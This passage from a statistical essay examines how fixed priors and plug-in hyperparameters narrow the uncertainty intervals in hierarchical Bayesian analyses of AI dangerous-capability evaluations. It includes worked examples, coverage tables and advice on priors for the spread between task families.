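In a second, less reassuring example from their paper, two simulated models each answer half the questions correctly in two large tasks, but in a task with 200 questions model A gets 100 right and model B gets 115. The bootstrap interval for the difference in mean accuracy, A minus B, is −0.059 to 0.010. A hierarchical model gives −0.021 to −0.003, correctly indicating that B is better. But its hyperpriors centre A's rates on 0.500 and B's on 0.525, with as much weight as about 4,000 earlier answers, and allow almost no deviation from these values.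 If B had also got 100 right, the estimated gap would still have been 0.012, compared with 0.013 for the actual results. Almost all of the estimated gap therefore comes from the prior, as does the narrowness of the interval.

AISI's HiBayES is the best-developed full model in this group. For one AI model tested in several domains, it works on the logit scale:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{logit}(\theta_j) &\sim \text{Normal}(m,\ \sigma), & \sigma &\sim \text{HalfNormal}(0.1)\\
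m &= \mu_0+\sigma_0 z, & \sigma_0 &\sim \text{HalfNormal}(0.5), \quad \mu_0,\,z \sim \text{Normal}(0,1)
\end{aligned}$$

A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. The spread between domains, σ, is uncertain, but the 0.1 that controls its prior is a constant. AISI used other constants in the same paper for GAIA, where models tended to either pass every attempt at a task or fail every attempt. There it switched to a beta-binomial model with a Gamma prior on the concentration (mean 10) and half-normal scales from 0.1 to 1.

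AISI fitted the two-domain model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rates were 0.47 for coding (interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). Merging all the answers would give 0.78, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate lies midway between the two domain estimates, and its interval spans both.

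With this many questions, the constants hardly affect the two domain estimates, though they would with only a few attempts per domain. They do affect any claim about a third domain, because the data cover only two domains, however many questions each has. The two estimates have a standard deviation of 1.26 on the logit scale, but the prior puts 95% of its probability on values of σ below 0.2, and the most probable value given the data is about 0.35. The resulting interval for an untested domain is roughly 0.48 to 0.83. A rate outside the range of the two tested domains is therefore unlikely under the model, although the third of three exchangeable domains has a two-in-three chance of being the highest or lowest.

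### How common fixing is

Nobody seems to have counted how often evaluators use each treatment. Bowyer and colleagues write that when evaluators report uncertainty, they mostly use the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. AISI writes that most evaluation reports give only point estimates. Both groups were arguing for a change in practice, and neither gives figures, but their descriptions are consistent with the uneven reporting in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1.

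Fixed priors and full models both seem common in published Bayesian methods, and full models also appear in work on dangerous capabilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet, on five tasks. The researchers fitted models with independent effects for each task and models with partial pooling across tasks. They chose a partially pooled model by cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts data left out of the fit.

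So the most common problem is probably having no model of the differences between families, rather than a badly chosen fixed prior. The two are closely related, because an interval for the population mean that treats every attempt as independent assumes that the spread between families is zero, as complete pooling does. An evaluator who switches to a hierarchical model with a fixed, moderate spread will usually get a wider interval, though it may still be too narrow.

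### Why evaluators fix priors

The simplest reason to fix a prior is speed. Ergun and colleagues' program takes 13 millionths of a second per prediction and fits in under 8 kilobytes, because a beta prior with known constants needs only addition and division to update. A full model usually needs simulation. HiBayES runs four chains of several thousand random draws each, and the analyst must then check that the chains agree. Speed matters if a program has to make millions of predictions, but it is a poor reason to fix the prior in a dangerous-capability evaluation because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, the Bayesian computation takes negligible resources compared with running the evaluation.

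Transparency is a better reason to fix a prior. Anyone can check a Beta(1, 1) calculation by hand, and Hariri and colleagues cite easy auditing as an advantage of their closed-form intervals. Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors on performance because they want the results, not the analyst's expectations, to determine the error bars. Kher and colleagues assume independent prompts partly because modelling the dependence would require more assumptions. AISI, by contrast, argues that priors make assumptions explicit, so other researchers can criticize them, and that a uniform prior is often implausible. It recommends using mildly informative priors and checking what results they imply before seeing any data. That check would have shown that a hyperprior with a mean concentration of 20,000 is not vague, although a reader could easily mistake it for a vague one.

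Evaluators may also want to settle the analysis before they see the results, so that nobody can adjust the prior to get a convenient interval. This is a good reason to choose constants in advance, but they can be a hyperprior's constants rather than the prior's. HiBayES's page, *Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling Framework for AI Evaluation Statistics*, presents the software as a tool for repeating a planned analysis, with version control for the data, code and fitted models. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) also specifies its hyperprior in advance, but uses it only to decide which tasks deserve more runs, so a poor choice wastes some runs without biasing the final estimate. The prior matters more in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which ends an evaluation once a hierarchical model's interval is narrow enough. If the prior makes the interval too narrow, the evaluation ends too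 early.

The strongest argument for fixing a prior is stability. With a handful of families, the data may fit a spread of zero about as well as a large one. Maximum-likelihood estimates can then go to zero or infinity, which is why *The Resolution Hypothesis* caps its concentration and the robotics ratings use fixed widths. Llewellyn and colleagues avoided a fuller model of their clusters because it would have too many parameters for small samples. A full model with a sensible hyperprior also gives finite answers here, but as the five-family example shows, the answer can depend almost entirely on the hyperprior. An analyst who fixes the spread at 0.15 has at least stated the assumption in units that a reader can judge, but can't justify reporting one interval as though 0.15 were known to be right. Repeating the calculation with other values would show how much the interval depends on that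 choice. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this systematically by letting the hyperparameters vary within set ranges and reporting the whole range of posteriors.

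## Why treating hyperparameters as known narrows an interval

The case against fixing the between-family spread at one value is that allowing for other values would usually widen the interval. Part of the argument is an algebraic identity, which always holds, but the rest depends on the particular evaluation, so the interval may not widen.

### The variance that a single value removes

Let η stand for the hyperparameters and θ for the success rate that the analyst wants to know. The law of total variance, which earlier separated the luck of the attempts from the choice of tasks, also applies to a posterior distribution:

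$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid y,\eta)\mid y\big]}_{\text{average conditional variance}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid y,\eta]\mid y\big)}_{\text{variance of the conditional means}}$$

The average conditional variance is the uncertainty about θ that would remain if we knew η, averaged over the plausible values of η. The variance of the conditional means measures how much the best estimate of θ changes as η changes. If the analyst fixes η at one value, the estimate can't change, so this variance is zero.

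Suppose a system succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts on one family, and the concentration is 10. After seeing all the results, the analyst thinks the mean across families is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. If it is 0.1, the posterior for this family is Beta(4, 16), with mean 0.20 and variance 0.0076. If it is 0.3, the posterior is Beta(6, 14), with mean 0.30 and variance 0.0100. The average of these variances is 0.0088. The two posterior means each lie 0.05 from their average of 0.25, which adds 0.0025, so the total variance is 0.0113 and the standard deviation is 0.106. Fixing the mean across families at 0.2 instead gives Beta(5, 15), with a standard deviation of 0.094. The interval shrinks by 11%, even though 0.2 is a sensible value.

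Two more things must be true before we can conclude that a reported interval is too narrow. First, the estimate of θ must depend on η, because otherwise fixing η removes no variation in that estimate. Second, the conditional variance at the chosen value of η must not exceed the average conditional variance by enough to offset the variance lost by fixing η. In the example, it was slightly above the average (0.0089 against 0.0088), but the difference was far too small to offset the loss.

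Critics of plug-in methods often describe the fault differently, as using the same data twice. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, recount Dennis Lindley's quip that the only thing worse than a frequentist is an empirical Bayesian, who looks at the data, picks a prior to match and then proceeds as if the prior had come first. They add that the interval depends on how the analyst estimated η, so switching from maximum likelihood to matching means and variances changes it even with the same data and model. Lecture notes by Berestycki and Sejdinovic (2019) list the double use of data and the neglect of uncertainty about η as separate faults.

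For the width of the interval, I think the neglect of uncertainty is what matters, and the identity shows why.

Setting η to a constant from last year's evaluation uses this year's data only once, but it still removes the variance of the conditional means. A full hierarchical model keeps that variance while using every family's results to learn about both η and θ.

### An uncertain mean

The size of the loss is easiest to calculate in a normal model. Let y_j be the observed rate in family j, with sampling variance V, and let the true rates vary around μ with variance τ²:

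$$y_j\mid\theta_j\sim N(\theta_j,\,V),\qquad \theta_j\mid\mu,\tau\sim N(\mu,\,\tau^2),\qquad B=\frac{V}{V+\tau^2}$$

The *shrinkage weight* B is how far partial pooling moves a family's estimate toward the mean, as a fraction of the distance between them. The corresponding weight in the beta model is κ/(κ+n). If the analyst knows μ and τ, the posterior for θ_j has mean (1−B)y_j + Bμ and variance (1−B)V.

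Now suppose the analyst knows τ but has to estimate μ from J families. Each observed rate differs from μ with variance V+τ², so with a flat prior the posterior for μ is centred on the average ȳ and has variance (V+τ²)/J. When μ moves by one unit, the estimate of θ_j moves by B units. The variance of the conditional means is therefore B²(V+τ²)/J, and because B(V+τ²) = V, this simplifies to BV/J. The total is

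$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta_j\mid y,\tau)=V\left[(1-B)+\frac{B}{J}\right]$$

which is also the exact result that van der Merwe, Groenewald and van der Merwe (1988), in *Approximated Bayes and Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, start from. A plug-in method puts ȳ in place of μ and reports only (1−B)V.

With five families and B = 0.8, the plug-in variance is 0.20V and the full variance is 0.36V, so the plug-in interval is √(0.20/0.36) = 0.745 times as wide as it should be. The nominal 95% interval therefore extends only 1.96 × 0.745 = 1.46 true standard errors either side of the estimate. Because the error in the estimate is exactly normal here, the interval contains the family's true rate 86% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

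| Number of families | B = 0.2 | B = 0.5 | B = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 94.4% | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| 50 | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.1% |

The loss of width is serious only when there are few families and pooling is heavy. With ten attempts per family, B = 0.8 corresponds to a concentration of 40, which means the families are very similar. With three attempts, a concentration of 12 is enough, so tasks too expensive to run many times reach the right-hand column more easily. In the earlier example with 0, 1, 3, 7 and 9 successes, the estimated concentration was about 1 and B was about 0.09. Leaving out the uncertainty in the mean narrows the interval there by only 1%, which is why the plug-in interval for the best family (0.61 to 0.99) was so close to the full model's.

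### An uncertain spread

The analyst usually has to estimate τ as well, and therefore B. The estimate for family j can be written as y_j − B(y_j − ȳ), so an error in B matters in proportion to the family's distance from the average. If v is the posterior variance of B, and B̂ its posterior mean, the total becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta_j\mid y)=V(1-\hat B)+\frac{\hat B V}{J}+v\,(y_j-\bar y)^2$$

Van der Merwe and colleagues apply this to a well-known data set, the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each. Here V is 0.00434 and B̂ is 0.675. For the best batter, who hit 0.395 when the average was 0.266, the three terms are 0.00141, 0.00016 and 0.00056. A plug-in interval with the same B̂ would use only the first term and would be 81% as wide as the full interval. For a batter close to the average, the third term, for the spread, is almost zero, and the plug-in interval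 is 95% as wide. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer worries most about the family far above the average, and the plug-in method narrows that family's interval the most.

Pooling still helps when the intervals allow for all this uncertainty. In *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* (Morris, 1983), the corrected 95% intervals for the same players contain all 18 season averages and are 37% shorter than the intervals that treat each player separately.

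Real plug-in methods often do worse than this comparison suggests, because they also overestimate B. *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* (Morris and Tang, 2011) explains that B is a convex function of τ², so errors in τ² don't average out in B. Suppose τ² equals V, which makes B 0.5, and the estimate of τ² is equally likely to be 0 or 2V. The estimate is right on average, but the resulting B is 1 or 1/3, which averages 0.67.

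The estimated variance of the true rates across families is often exactly zero, because the usual method subtracts V from the observed variance and replaces any negative result with zero. When the mean is also estimated, this happens with probability P(χ²_{J−1} ≤ (J−1)B), where χ² is the chi-squared distribution. For B = 0.8, that is 47% of data sets with five families and about 16% with 50. When the estimate is zero, the plug-in variance V(1−B̂) is also zero, so an analyst who takes it literally would report that every family has exactly the average rate, with no uncertainty.

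Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, give a less extreme case, using an index of success in heart surgery at ten New York hospitals, scaled so that V = 1 and the mean is zero. A test would not reject the hypothesis that all ten hospitals are equally good even at the 30% level, though they remark that few doctors would believe it. The maximum likelihood estimate of B is 0.86. A full model with a flat prior on τ² gives 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.22. For the best hospital, which scored 2.05, the plug-in interval runs from −0.45 to 1.02 and the full model's from −0.67 to 2.43. The plug-in interval is less than half as wide and excludes the hospital's own score. Overestimating B removes more variance (0.29) than ignoring the uncertainty about it (0.20).

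### Corrections, and why they struggle with very few families

Morris's 1983 paper offers a correction that needs no simulation. With an estimated mean, it uses

$$\hat B=\frac{J-3}{J-1}\cdot\frac{V}{V+\hat\tau^2},\qquad v=\frac{2\hat B^2}{J-3}$$

in the three-term formula above. The factor (J−3)/(J−1) offsets the upward bias in B, and v restores the uncertainty about it. Morris reports mathematical and numerical evidence, though no formal proof, that the intervals reach their stated coverage whenever the formula applies, and says that their one flaw is being too wide when the observed rates are close together.

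Dangerous-capability evaluations often have too few task families for this correction to work well. It divides by J−3, so it is undefined for three families and meaningless for two, the number of tasks in Anthropic's virology evaluation. At five families, v equals B̂², so the standard deviation of B is as large as the estimate itself. If the estimated spread is zero, B̂ is 0.5 and v is 0.25. That is the largest variance a quantity between 0 and 1 can have, the same as that of a fair coin toss scored 0 or 1. The formula then implies that five families can't settle whether to pool completely or not at all. This is far better than a zero-width interval, but it gives the analyst little guidance.

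Nan Laird and Thomas Louis proposed another remedy in 1987, a bootstrap. The analyst fits the hyperparameters, simulates new family rates and new results from the fitted model, and refits the hyperparameters to each simulated data set. Each refitted pair gives a posterior for the real data, and the final interval comes from the average of these posteriors. The spread of the refitted values approximates the uncertainty about η. Polson and colleagues interpret the method as restoring the uncertainty that the plug-in step discards, and as a sign that a full hierarchical model was the right approach from the start.

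However, the bootstrap simulates data from the first fit. If the estimated spread in that fit is zero, every simulated family has the same true rate, and with five families about 59% of the refits will give zero again. The remaining refits widen the interval, but they also use data simulated with no true differences between families.

A full hierarchical model avoids this, but with so few families the choice of hyperprior matters. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows that results can never rule out a spread of zero, so a prior that is flat on the logarithm of τ puts infinite weight there and doesn't produce a valid posterior. A flat prior on τ itself works with three or more groups, and a flat prior on τ² needs at least four, the same minimum as Morris's correction. Gelman worries that with four or five groups even the flat prior on τ will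 overestimate the spread, and recommends a prior that declines gently for large values. Morris and Tang prefer the flat prior on τ² because its intervals keep their coverage. They disagree partly because their purposes differ, since overestimating the spread worsens the estimates for individual families but seldom makes intervals too narrow.

The statistician I. J. Good took a more forgiving view of plug-in methods, which Polson and colleagues endorse. He treated them as an approximation to the full model that works when the hyperparameters can be estimated precisely from the data, typically because there are many groups. Morris (2008), in *Comment*, warns that plug-in intervals can be much too narrow when groups are few or moderate in number, and simulations support this. According to *Rejoinder* (2011), a reply to comments on Morris and Tang's paper, people regularly report the nominal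 coverage of such intervals, but it is unclear how often anyone has verified it.

### Five families with ten successes between them

Suppose a system makes ten attempts at each of five task families and succeeds 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 times. The overall rate is 10 out of 50, or 0.20, and the analyst wants a 95% interval for the population mean μ.

| Treatment of the spread | Standard error | Half-width | Interval |
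|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts independent (spread zero) | 0.057 | 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Concentration fixed at 20 | 0.068 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.33 |
| Spread estimated, normal quantile | 0.130 | 0.26 | −0.06 to 0.46 |
| Spread estimated, t quantile | 0.130 | 0.36 | −0.16 to 0.56 |

If the attempts are independent, the variance of the mean rate is 0.2 × 0.8/50 = 0.0032. A concentration of 20 implies an intraclass correlation of 1/21, and the resulting design effect of 1 + 9/21 raises the variance to 0.0046. The analyst can instead estimate the spread from the five observed rates, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Their sample variance is 0.085, which includes both real differences between families and chance variation in the attempts. Dividing it by five gives a variance of 0.017 for the mean rate.

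A concentration of 20 implies a spread of only 0.09, but the estimate from these results is about 0.27. If the concentration were 20 and the mean 0.2, at least one of five families would reach seven successes in only about 3% of evaluations. The interval's width does not reflect this conflict, because the fixed concentration would have produced the same half-width of 0.13 if the system had succeeded exactly twice in every family. If the true spread is as large as the estimate, the interval with the fixed concentration contains the population mean only about 69% of the time, and the interval that treats attempts as independent contains it about 61% of the time.

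Estimating the spread doubles the half-width, but using the normal quantile of 1.96 still treats the estimate as exact. With only five rates, the right multiplier for normally distributed rates is 2.78, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and an interval that uses 1.96 has 88% coverage. The t interval is also the Bayesian posterior interval for μ under a flat prior on the logarithm of the total variance of the family rates. Because every family has the same number of attempts, the best estimate of μ is 0.20 whatever the spread. The variance of the conditional means is therefore zero, and the extra width comes entirely from the average conditional variance, which is twice the plug-in value. Treating the spread as known can thus narrow an interval without changing the estimate.

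Success rates cannot be negative, but the lower endpoints are, because the normal and t intervals extend equally far in both directions from 0.20, whereas the rates themselves are bunched near zero with one far above. Cutting the interval off at zero does not reduce coverage, but it does not change the upper end, where the method is more likely to fail. When most families have low rates and a few have high ones, a sample that misses the high ones has both a low average and a small standard error, so the interval is too low and too short. Calculating on the log-odds scale and converting back gives 0.05 to 0.55 with the normal quantile and 0.03 to 0.71 with the t quantile. Both intervals contain only possible rates and have higher upper ends. They are still approximations, and none of these formulas works when the system fails every attempt, because the estimated variance is then zero.

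### When the conclusion fails

A fixed spread can be too large, and then the interval is too wide. Suppose the analyst knows the mean and fixes the spread at τ₀, which gives a shrinkage weight b. The analyst reports a variance of (1−b)V, but the actual error variance of the estimate is (1−b)²V + b²τ². The difference works out to

$$\text{reported variance}-\text{actual variance}=b^2\,(\tau_0^2-\tau^2)$$

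so the interval is too wide if τ₀ is above the true spread and too narrow if it is below. The two mistakes are far from equally costly. If the true shrinkage weight is 0.8 and the analyst fixes it at 0.2, coverage rises to 97%. If the true weight is 0.2 and the analyst fixes it at 0.8, coverage drops to 41%. An evaluator who must fix the spread should therefore err toward a large one.

Some plug-in methods overstate the spread of the true rates. Berestycki and Sejdinovic's notes describe one that fits a beta distribution to the mean and variance of the observed rates, which vary by chance even when the true rates are identical. In that case, with ten attempts per family, the method would give a concentration of about 9, although the true value is infinite.

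A plug-in method also becomes more accurate with many families, because the terms it leaves out shrink roughly in proportion to 1/J. *The Resolution Hypothesis* fits its prior to a pool of 100 artifacts for each task and states that its credible intervals are conditional on the fitted hyperparameters. By Morris's formula, with 100 groups and B = 0.8, such intervals are typically only 5% or 6% too narrow. The paper does refit the prior, in each of 1,000 simulated pools per task, when it checks whether picking the best artifact inflates the results. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, likewise holds five fitted hyperparameters constant when it computes intervals for its agents' scores. Ignoring the uncertainty in the hyperparameters that describe tasks is probably minor, because the benchmark has 115 difficulty parameters for groups of tasks, but it may matter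 more for those that describe agents, because there are only 13 agents.

Adding more families doesn't reduce the error from fixing a hyperparameter in advance, because the difference between reported and actual variance doesn't depend on J, the number of families. It only makes a bad choice easier to detect. In a blog discussion, *actually id just do full bayes*, Gelman (2016) suggests setting the hyperparameters of huge hierarchical models to reasonable fixed values to save computing time. That advice is sound as long as someone checks that the values are reasonable, and a huge model has enough data for that check.

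The spread may also have no effect on the target's interval, and it had almost none for the suite average in the earlier example. In the normal model with an unknown mean and equal numbers of attempts, the posterior variance of the suite average is V(1−B)/J + BV/J = V/J. The spread cancels out, so fixing it at any value leaves the interval unchanged.

This exception doesn't extend to the mean. If the analyst plugs in ȳ and treats it as known, the reported variance of the suite average is only V(1−B)/J. For B = 0.8, the interval for the average is 45% as wide as it should be and has 62% coverage, however many families there are. This can happen even when the intervals for single families are nearly perfect, because the error in the estimated mean pushes every family's estimate in the same direction and averaging over families doesn't remove it.

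Finally, the main error may be in the interval's position. Suppose the analyst fixes the concentration for the same five families at 20 and the mean at 0.05 because earlier models rarely succeeded. The interval for the suite average is then 0.05–0.15, whereas the results alone give 0.11–0.29. Doubling the width of the first interval around its centre of 0.10 would barely extend it to the observed rate of 0.20. Fixing only the concentration at 20, with the mean at 0.20, still moves the interval for the family with seven successes from about 0.35–0.88 at the estimated concentration to 0.21–0.54.

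## When the system fails every task

A developer's case that a model lacks a dangerous capability is strongest when the model fails every attempt. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at each of five task families and never succeeds. The lower end of any interval is then zero, so only the upper end matters. The upper bounds below are one-sided, meaning there is a 95% posterior probability that the success rate is below them.

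The plug-in method gives the worst answer here. In the beta model, fifty failures are most probable when the mean μ is zero, whatever the concentration κ. Maximum likelihood therefore sets the mean to zero and can't estimate the concentration. The fitted prior puts all its weight on a success rate of zero, and so does the posterior for every family, tested or untested. An analyst who took this result literally would report, with no uncertainty, that the system can never succeed at any task of this kind.

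The usual repairs each correct either the zero mean or the zero spread, but not both. Ergun and colleagues add half a success and half a failure to each past record before averaging the records into a prior mean. That would raise each family's rate here to 0.5/11, or 0.045, but five equal rates would still give an estimated spread of zero. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) describes priors that keep the point estimate of the spread away from zero, but these would leave the mean at zero.

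### Fifty trials or five

The upper bound depends on how many independent trials the fifty attempts amount to. If the families are identical, they share one rate μ and the system fails every time with probability (1−μ)⁵⁰. At the other extreme, each family is either wholly solvable, so that every attempt succeeds, or wholly unsolvable. The mean μ is then the share of families that are solvable. One attempt settles the matter for its family and the other nine add nothing, so the probability of the results is (1−μ)⁵. With a uniform prior on μ, the two posteriors are

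$$\text{identical: } \mu\mid y\sim\text{Beta}(1,51),\qquad \text{all-or-nothing: } \mu\mid y\sim\text{Beta}(1,6)$$

A Beta(1, b) distribution exceeds u with probability (1−u)^b. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper bounds:

$$1-0.05^{1/51}=0.057,\qquad 1-0.05^{1/6}=0.39$$

The second bound is almost seven times the first. The two cases are the limits of the beta model as κ goes to infinity and to zero, and other values of κ give bounds in between. An intraclass correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of about 0.08, and 0.5 gives about 0.19. Under the all-or-nothing assumption, the bound would still be 0.39 after a thousand attempts at each family.

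That assumption is exaggerated for families but close to the truth for single tasks. In AISI's GAIA results, for example, models mostly either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt. A family that mixes easy and hard variants should give less extreme results. Three successes in ten attempts at one family would rule out the strict version of the assumption, but fifty failures are consistent with either extreme.

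### Putting odds on the two extremes

An analyst who doesn't know which extreme is closer to the truth can give each a prior probability and average. This is a full hierarchical model with the simplest possible hyperprior, one that allows only two values of the spread. The calculation needs the *marginal likelihood* of each extreme, which is the probability of the observed results averaged over the prior on μ:

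$$\int_0^1(1-\mu)^{50}\,d\mu=\frac{1}{51},\qquad \int_0^1(1-\mu)^{5}\,d\mu=\frac{1}{6}$$

If w is the prior weight on the all-or-nothing extreme, its posterior weight W and the probability that μ exceeds u are

$$W=\frac{w/6}{w/6+(1-w)/51},\qquad P(\mu>u\mid y)=W(1-u)^{6}+(1-W)(1-u)^{51}$$

The bound is the value of u at which this probability equals 0.05.

| Prior weight on all-or-nothing | Posterior weight | Upper bound for the population mean | Chance that an untested family is wholly solvable |
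|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.09 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 49% | 0.32 | 6.9% |
| 50% | 89% | 0.38 | 12.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.39 | 14.3% |

An analyst who is 90% sure that the families are identical should therefore report a bound of 0.32, which is much closer to the bound for the all-or-nothing extreme, which they consider unlikely. Even a small weight on that extreme raises the bound sharply, because a 95% bound depends on the upper tail of the posterior and only the all-or-nothing extreme puts much probability there. Above 10%, the exact weight has little effect.

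The posterior weight rises so far above the prior weight because fifty failures are 51/6, or 8.5, times as probable under the all-or-nothing extreme. This factor depends on the uniform prior for the mean, under which μ is as likely to be above a half as below it. If μ were even moderately large, fifty independent failures would be much less probable than five. If the analyst already expects low rates and uses a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has mean 0.1, the factor falls to 4.2 and the bound at even odds falls from 0.38 to 0.18. Because this prior changes the bound so much, the analyst needs a reason for choosing it that doesn't come from the same fifty failures.

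For an untested family, the upper bound is a poor summary of the risk. It is 0.06 with a 1% prior weight but jumps to 1 with a 10% weight, because the chance that the family is wholly solvable then exceeds 5%. The last column of the table is a better summary.

The order of the two extremes reverses for a tested family. One failure proves that an all-or-nothing family is unsolvable, so the assumption that gave the highest bound for the population mean gives a tested family a rate of exactly zero. Engineers who assess safety-critical systems know this problem because they also reason from long runs of tests in which nothing bad happened. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, points out that no prior is the worst case for every target quantity. An assessor who uses the worst-case prior for one quantity to estimate another gets an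 overly optimistic answer.

### Flat priors and simulated results

Giving each family its own uniform prior produces the opposite error. The posterior for a tested family is Beta(1, 11), which has an upper bound of 0.24, more than four times the bound for identical families. An untested family keeps its uniform prior, which has an upper bound of 0.95. These bounds are cautious, but the bound for an untested family does not depend on the test results. It would be 0.95 for any system and any set of tasks, even if the system had succeeded fifty times.

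A *prior predictive check* exposes this before the evaluation begins. The analyst draws hyperparameters and success rates from the prior, simulates results from them, and checks whether those results look plausible. According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), the check doesn't use the data twice, because it uses only simulated data. It also lets experts judge measurable quantities, which they find easier than judging a parameter such as κ.

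Under independent uniform priors, every count from 0 to 10 is equally likely in each family, so the chance that the system fails every task in all five families is (1/11)⁵, or about 1 in 161,000. The chance is 1 in 51 if the families are identical and 1 in 6 if they are all-or-nothing. An evaluator who has picked tasks because earlier models failed them expects total failure to be fairly common, and should reject a prior that makes it very rare.

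The check can't settle the choice between the other two. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) recommends a prior that can generate plausible data sets and allows a wider range than the observed data. Both remaining assumptions can generate fifty failures, but they differ in the other results they allow. With identical families the simulated counts stay close together, and with all-or-nothing families every count is 0 or 10. An expert who finds both patterns implausible has a reason to prefer an assumption in between.

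### Whether a hyperprior only moves the arbitrary choice

One objection to full hierarchical models is that they replace an arbitrary spread with an arbitrary distribution over spreads. A result of fifty failures and no successes is a good test of this objection. The hyperprior of Bowyer and colleagues, which has a mean concentration of 1, gives an upper bound of about 0.28 for the population mean. The hyperprior of Longjohn and colleagues, which has a mean concentration of 20,000, gives 0.057, the same bound as assuming identical families. The whole fivefold difference comes from the hyperpriors, since the two models are otherwise the same.

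Specialists in meta-analysis accept part of the objection. In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) warn that with only two to five studies, the posterior for the spread may closely resemble the prior. They add that no single prior is correct, so analysts with different beliefs may reach different conclusions from the same data. *The prior can generally only be understood* (2017) likewise describes the belief that the modelling of priors doesn't matter as a misconception, because aspects of a prior persist into the posterior.

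However, fixing the spread is more fragile than using a hyperprior. Fixing it puts a weight of 0 or 1 on each possibility, and the table shows that the bound depends heavily on whether the weight on the all-or-nothing extreme is exactly 0. A hyperprior doesn't have to be accurate to prevent the error, because any weight between 10% and 100% on that extreme puts the bound between 0.32 and 0.39. The drawback is that if the families really are identical, 0.32 is more than five times as high as it needs to be. But the fifty failures could not have shown that the families are identical, so the narrower bound would have rested on that assumption alone.

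A hyperprior can be as restrictive as a fixed value, and this is easy to miss. In HiBayES, AISI describes its priors as mildly informative, including the half-normal prior with scale 0.1 on the spread between domains. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates in coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8 logits (log-odds), and the model's prior probability of a gap that large was less than one in a million.

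The estimates were still good because AISI had thousands of answers. The standard error of the gap was about 0.07 logits, so the gap was 27 standard errors wide and no reasonable prior could shrink it much. With ten attempts in each domain, the standard error would be about 1.1. A gap of 1.8 would then be unremarkable, and the model would shrink it to about 0.03 logits, less than one percentage point. The analyst would conclude that the system is about equally good at coding and reasoning.

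Fifty failures contain even less information about the spread. With these constants, the upper bound is about 0.10 for the population mean, for each tested family and for an untested one. This is higher than 0.057 only because AISI's prior for the mean is centred on a success rate of 0.5. The three bounds are nearly equal because the prior assumes it, and relying on that assumption in a safety claim would be dangerous.

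### Gelman's advice on priors for a spread

In his 2006 paper, Gelman cautions against a flat prior on the spread when there are very few groups, using coaching programmes for a school test as an example. The flat prior works well with eight schools, but with only the first three, the posterior has a long tail of implausibly large spreads. He replaces the flat prior with a half-Cauchy distribution, which is nearly level at small values and then declines slowly, and sets its scale at 25 test points, slightly above the spread he expects.

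The same paper warns against the inverse-gamma prior with tiny constants, which was long a default in software. This prior looks vague but has a sharp peak near zero, so it makes groups appear more alike than the data require. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) partly supports the warning. In most of its simulations, half-t priors, the family that includes the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates of the spread. But the inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals with similar coverage, so the case against them is weaker for an analyst who cares only about the intervals.

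Gelman later moved to tighter priors. In *3 new priors you can’t do without* he recommends starting with a half-normal prior with scale 1, for variables scaled so that a difference of 1 is large, because "in the real world you won't have enough groups" for a flat prior. In *You don’t need a retina specialist* (2020) he replies to a researcher with five studies who asked why the scale is usually 0.5 or 1 and not 0.1. He answers that prior knowledge should decide. He considers 0.5 weakly informative for success-or-failure outcomes, and accepts 0.1 or 0.2 in fields such as policy analysis, where nobody expects huge effects.

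These scales are hard to judge until we convert them into success rates. Röver and colleagues calculate how far a group's true value is likely to lie from the mean under several half-normal priors. The table applies their 95% ranges to task families with a typical success rate of 0.05 or 0.50.

| Scale of the half-normal prior | Family rates if the typical rate is 0.05 | Family rates if the typical rate is 0.50 |
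|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.81 | 0.01 to 0.99 |

An expert on cyber tasks can judge from the first row whether nearly all exploit families could plausibly have success rates between 0.04 and 0.06. I think this is implausible for families chosen to cover different skills. A spread above 1 is "fairly extreme" in the medical categories that Röver and colleagues reproduce, but those categories were made for differences between clinical trials of a treatment. In HiBayES, even a scale of 0.5 would have made the observed spread of 1.26 logits unlikely.

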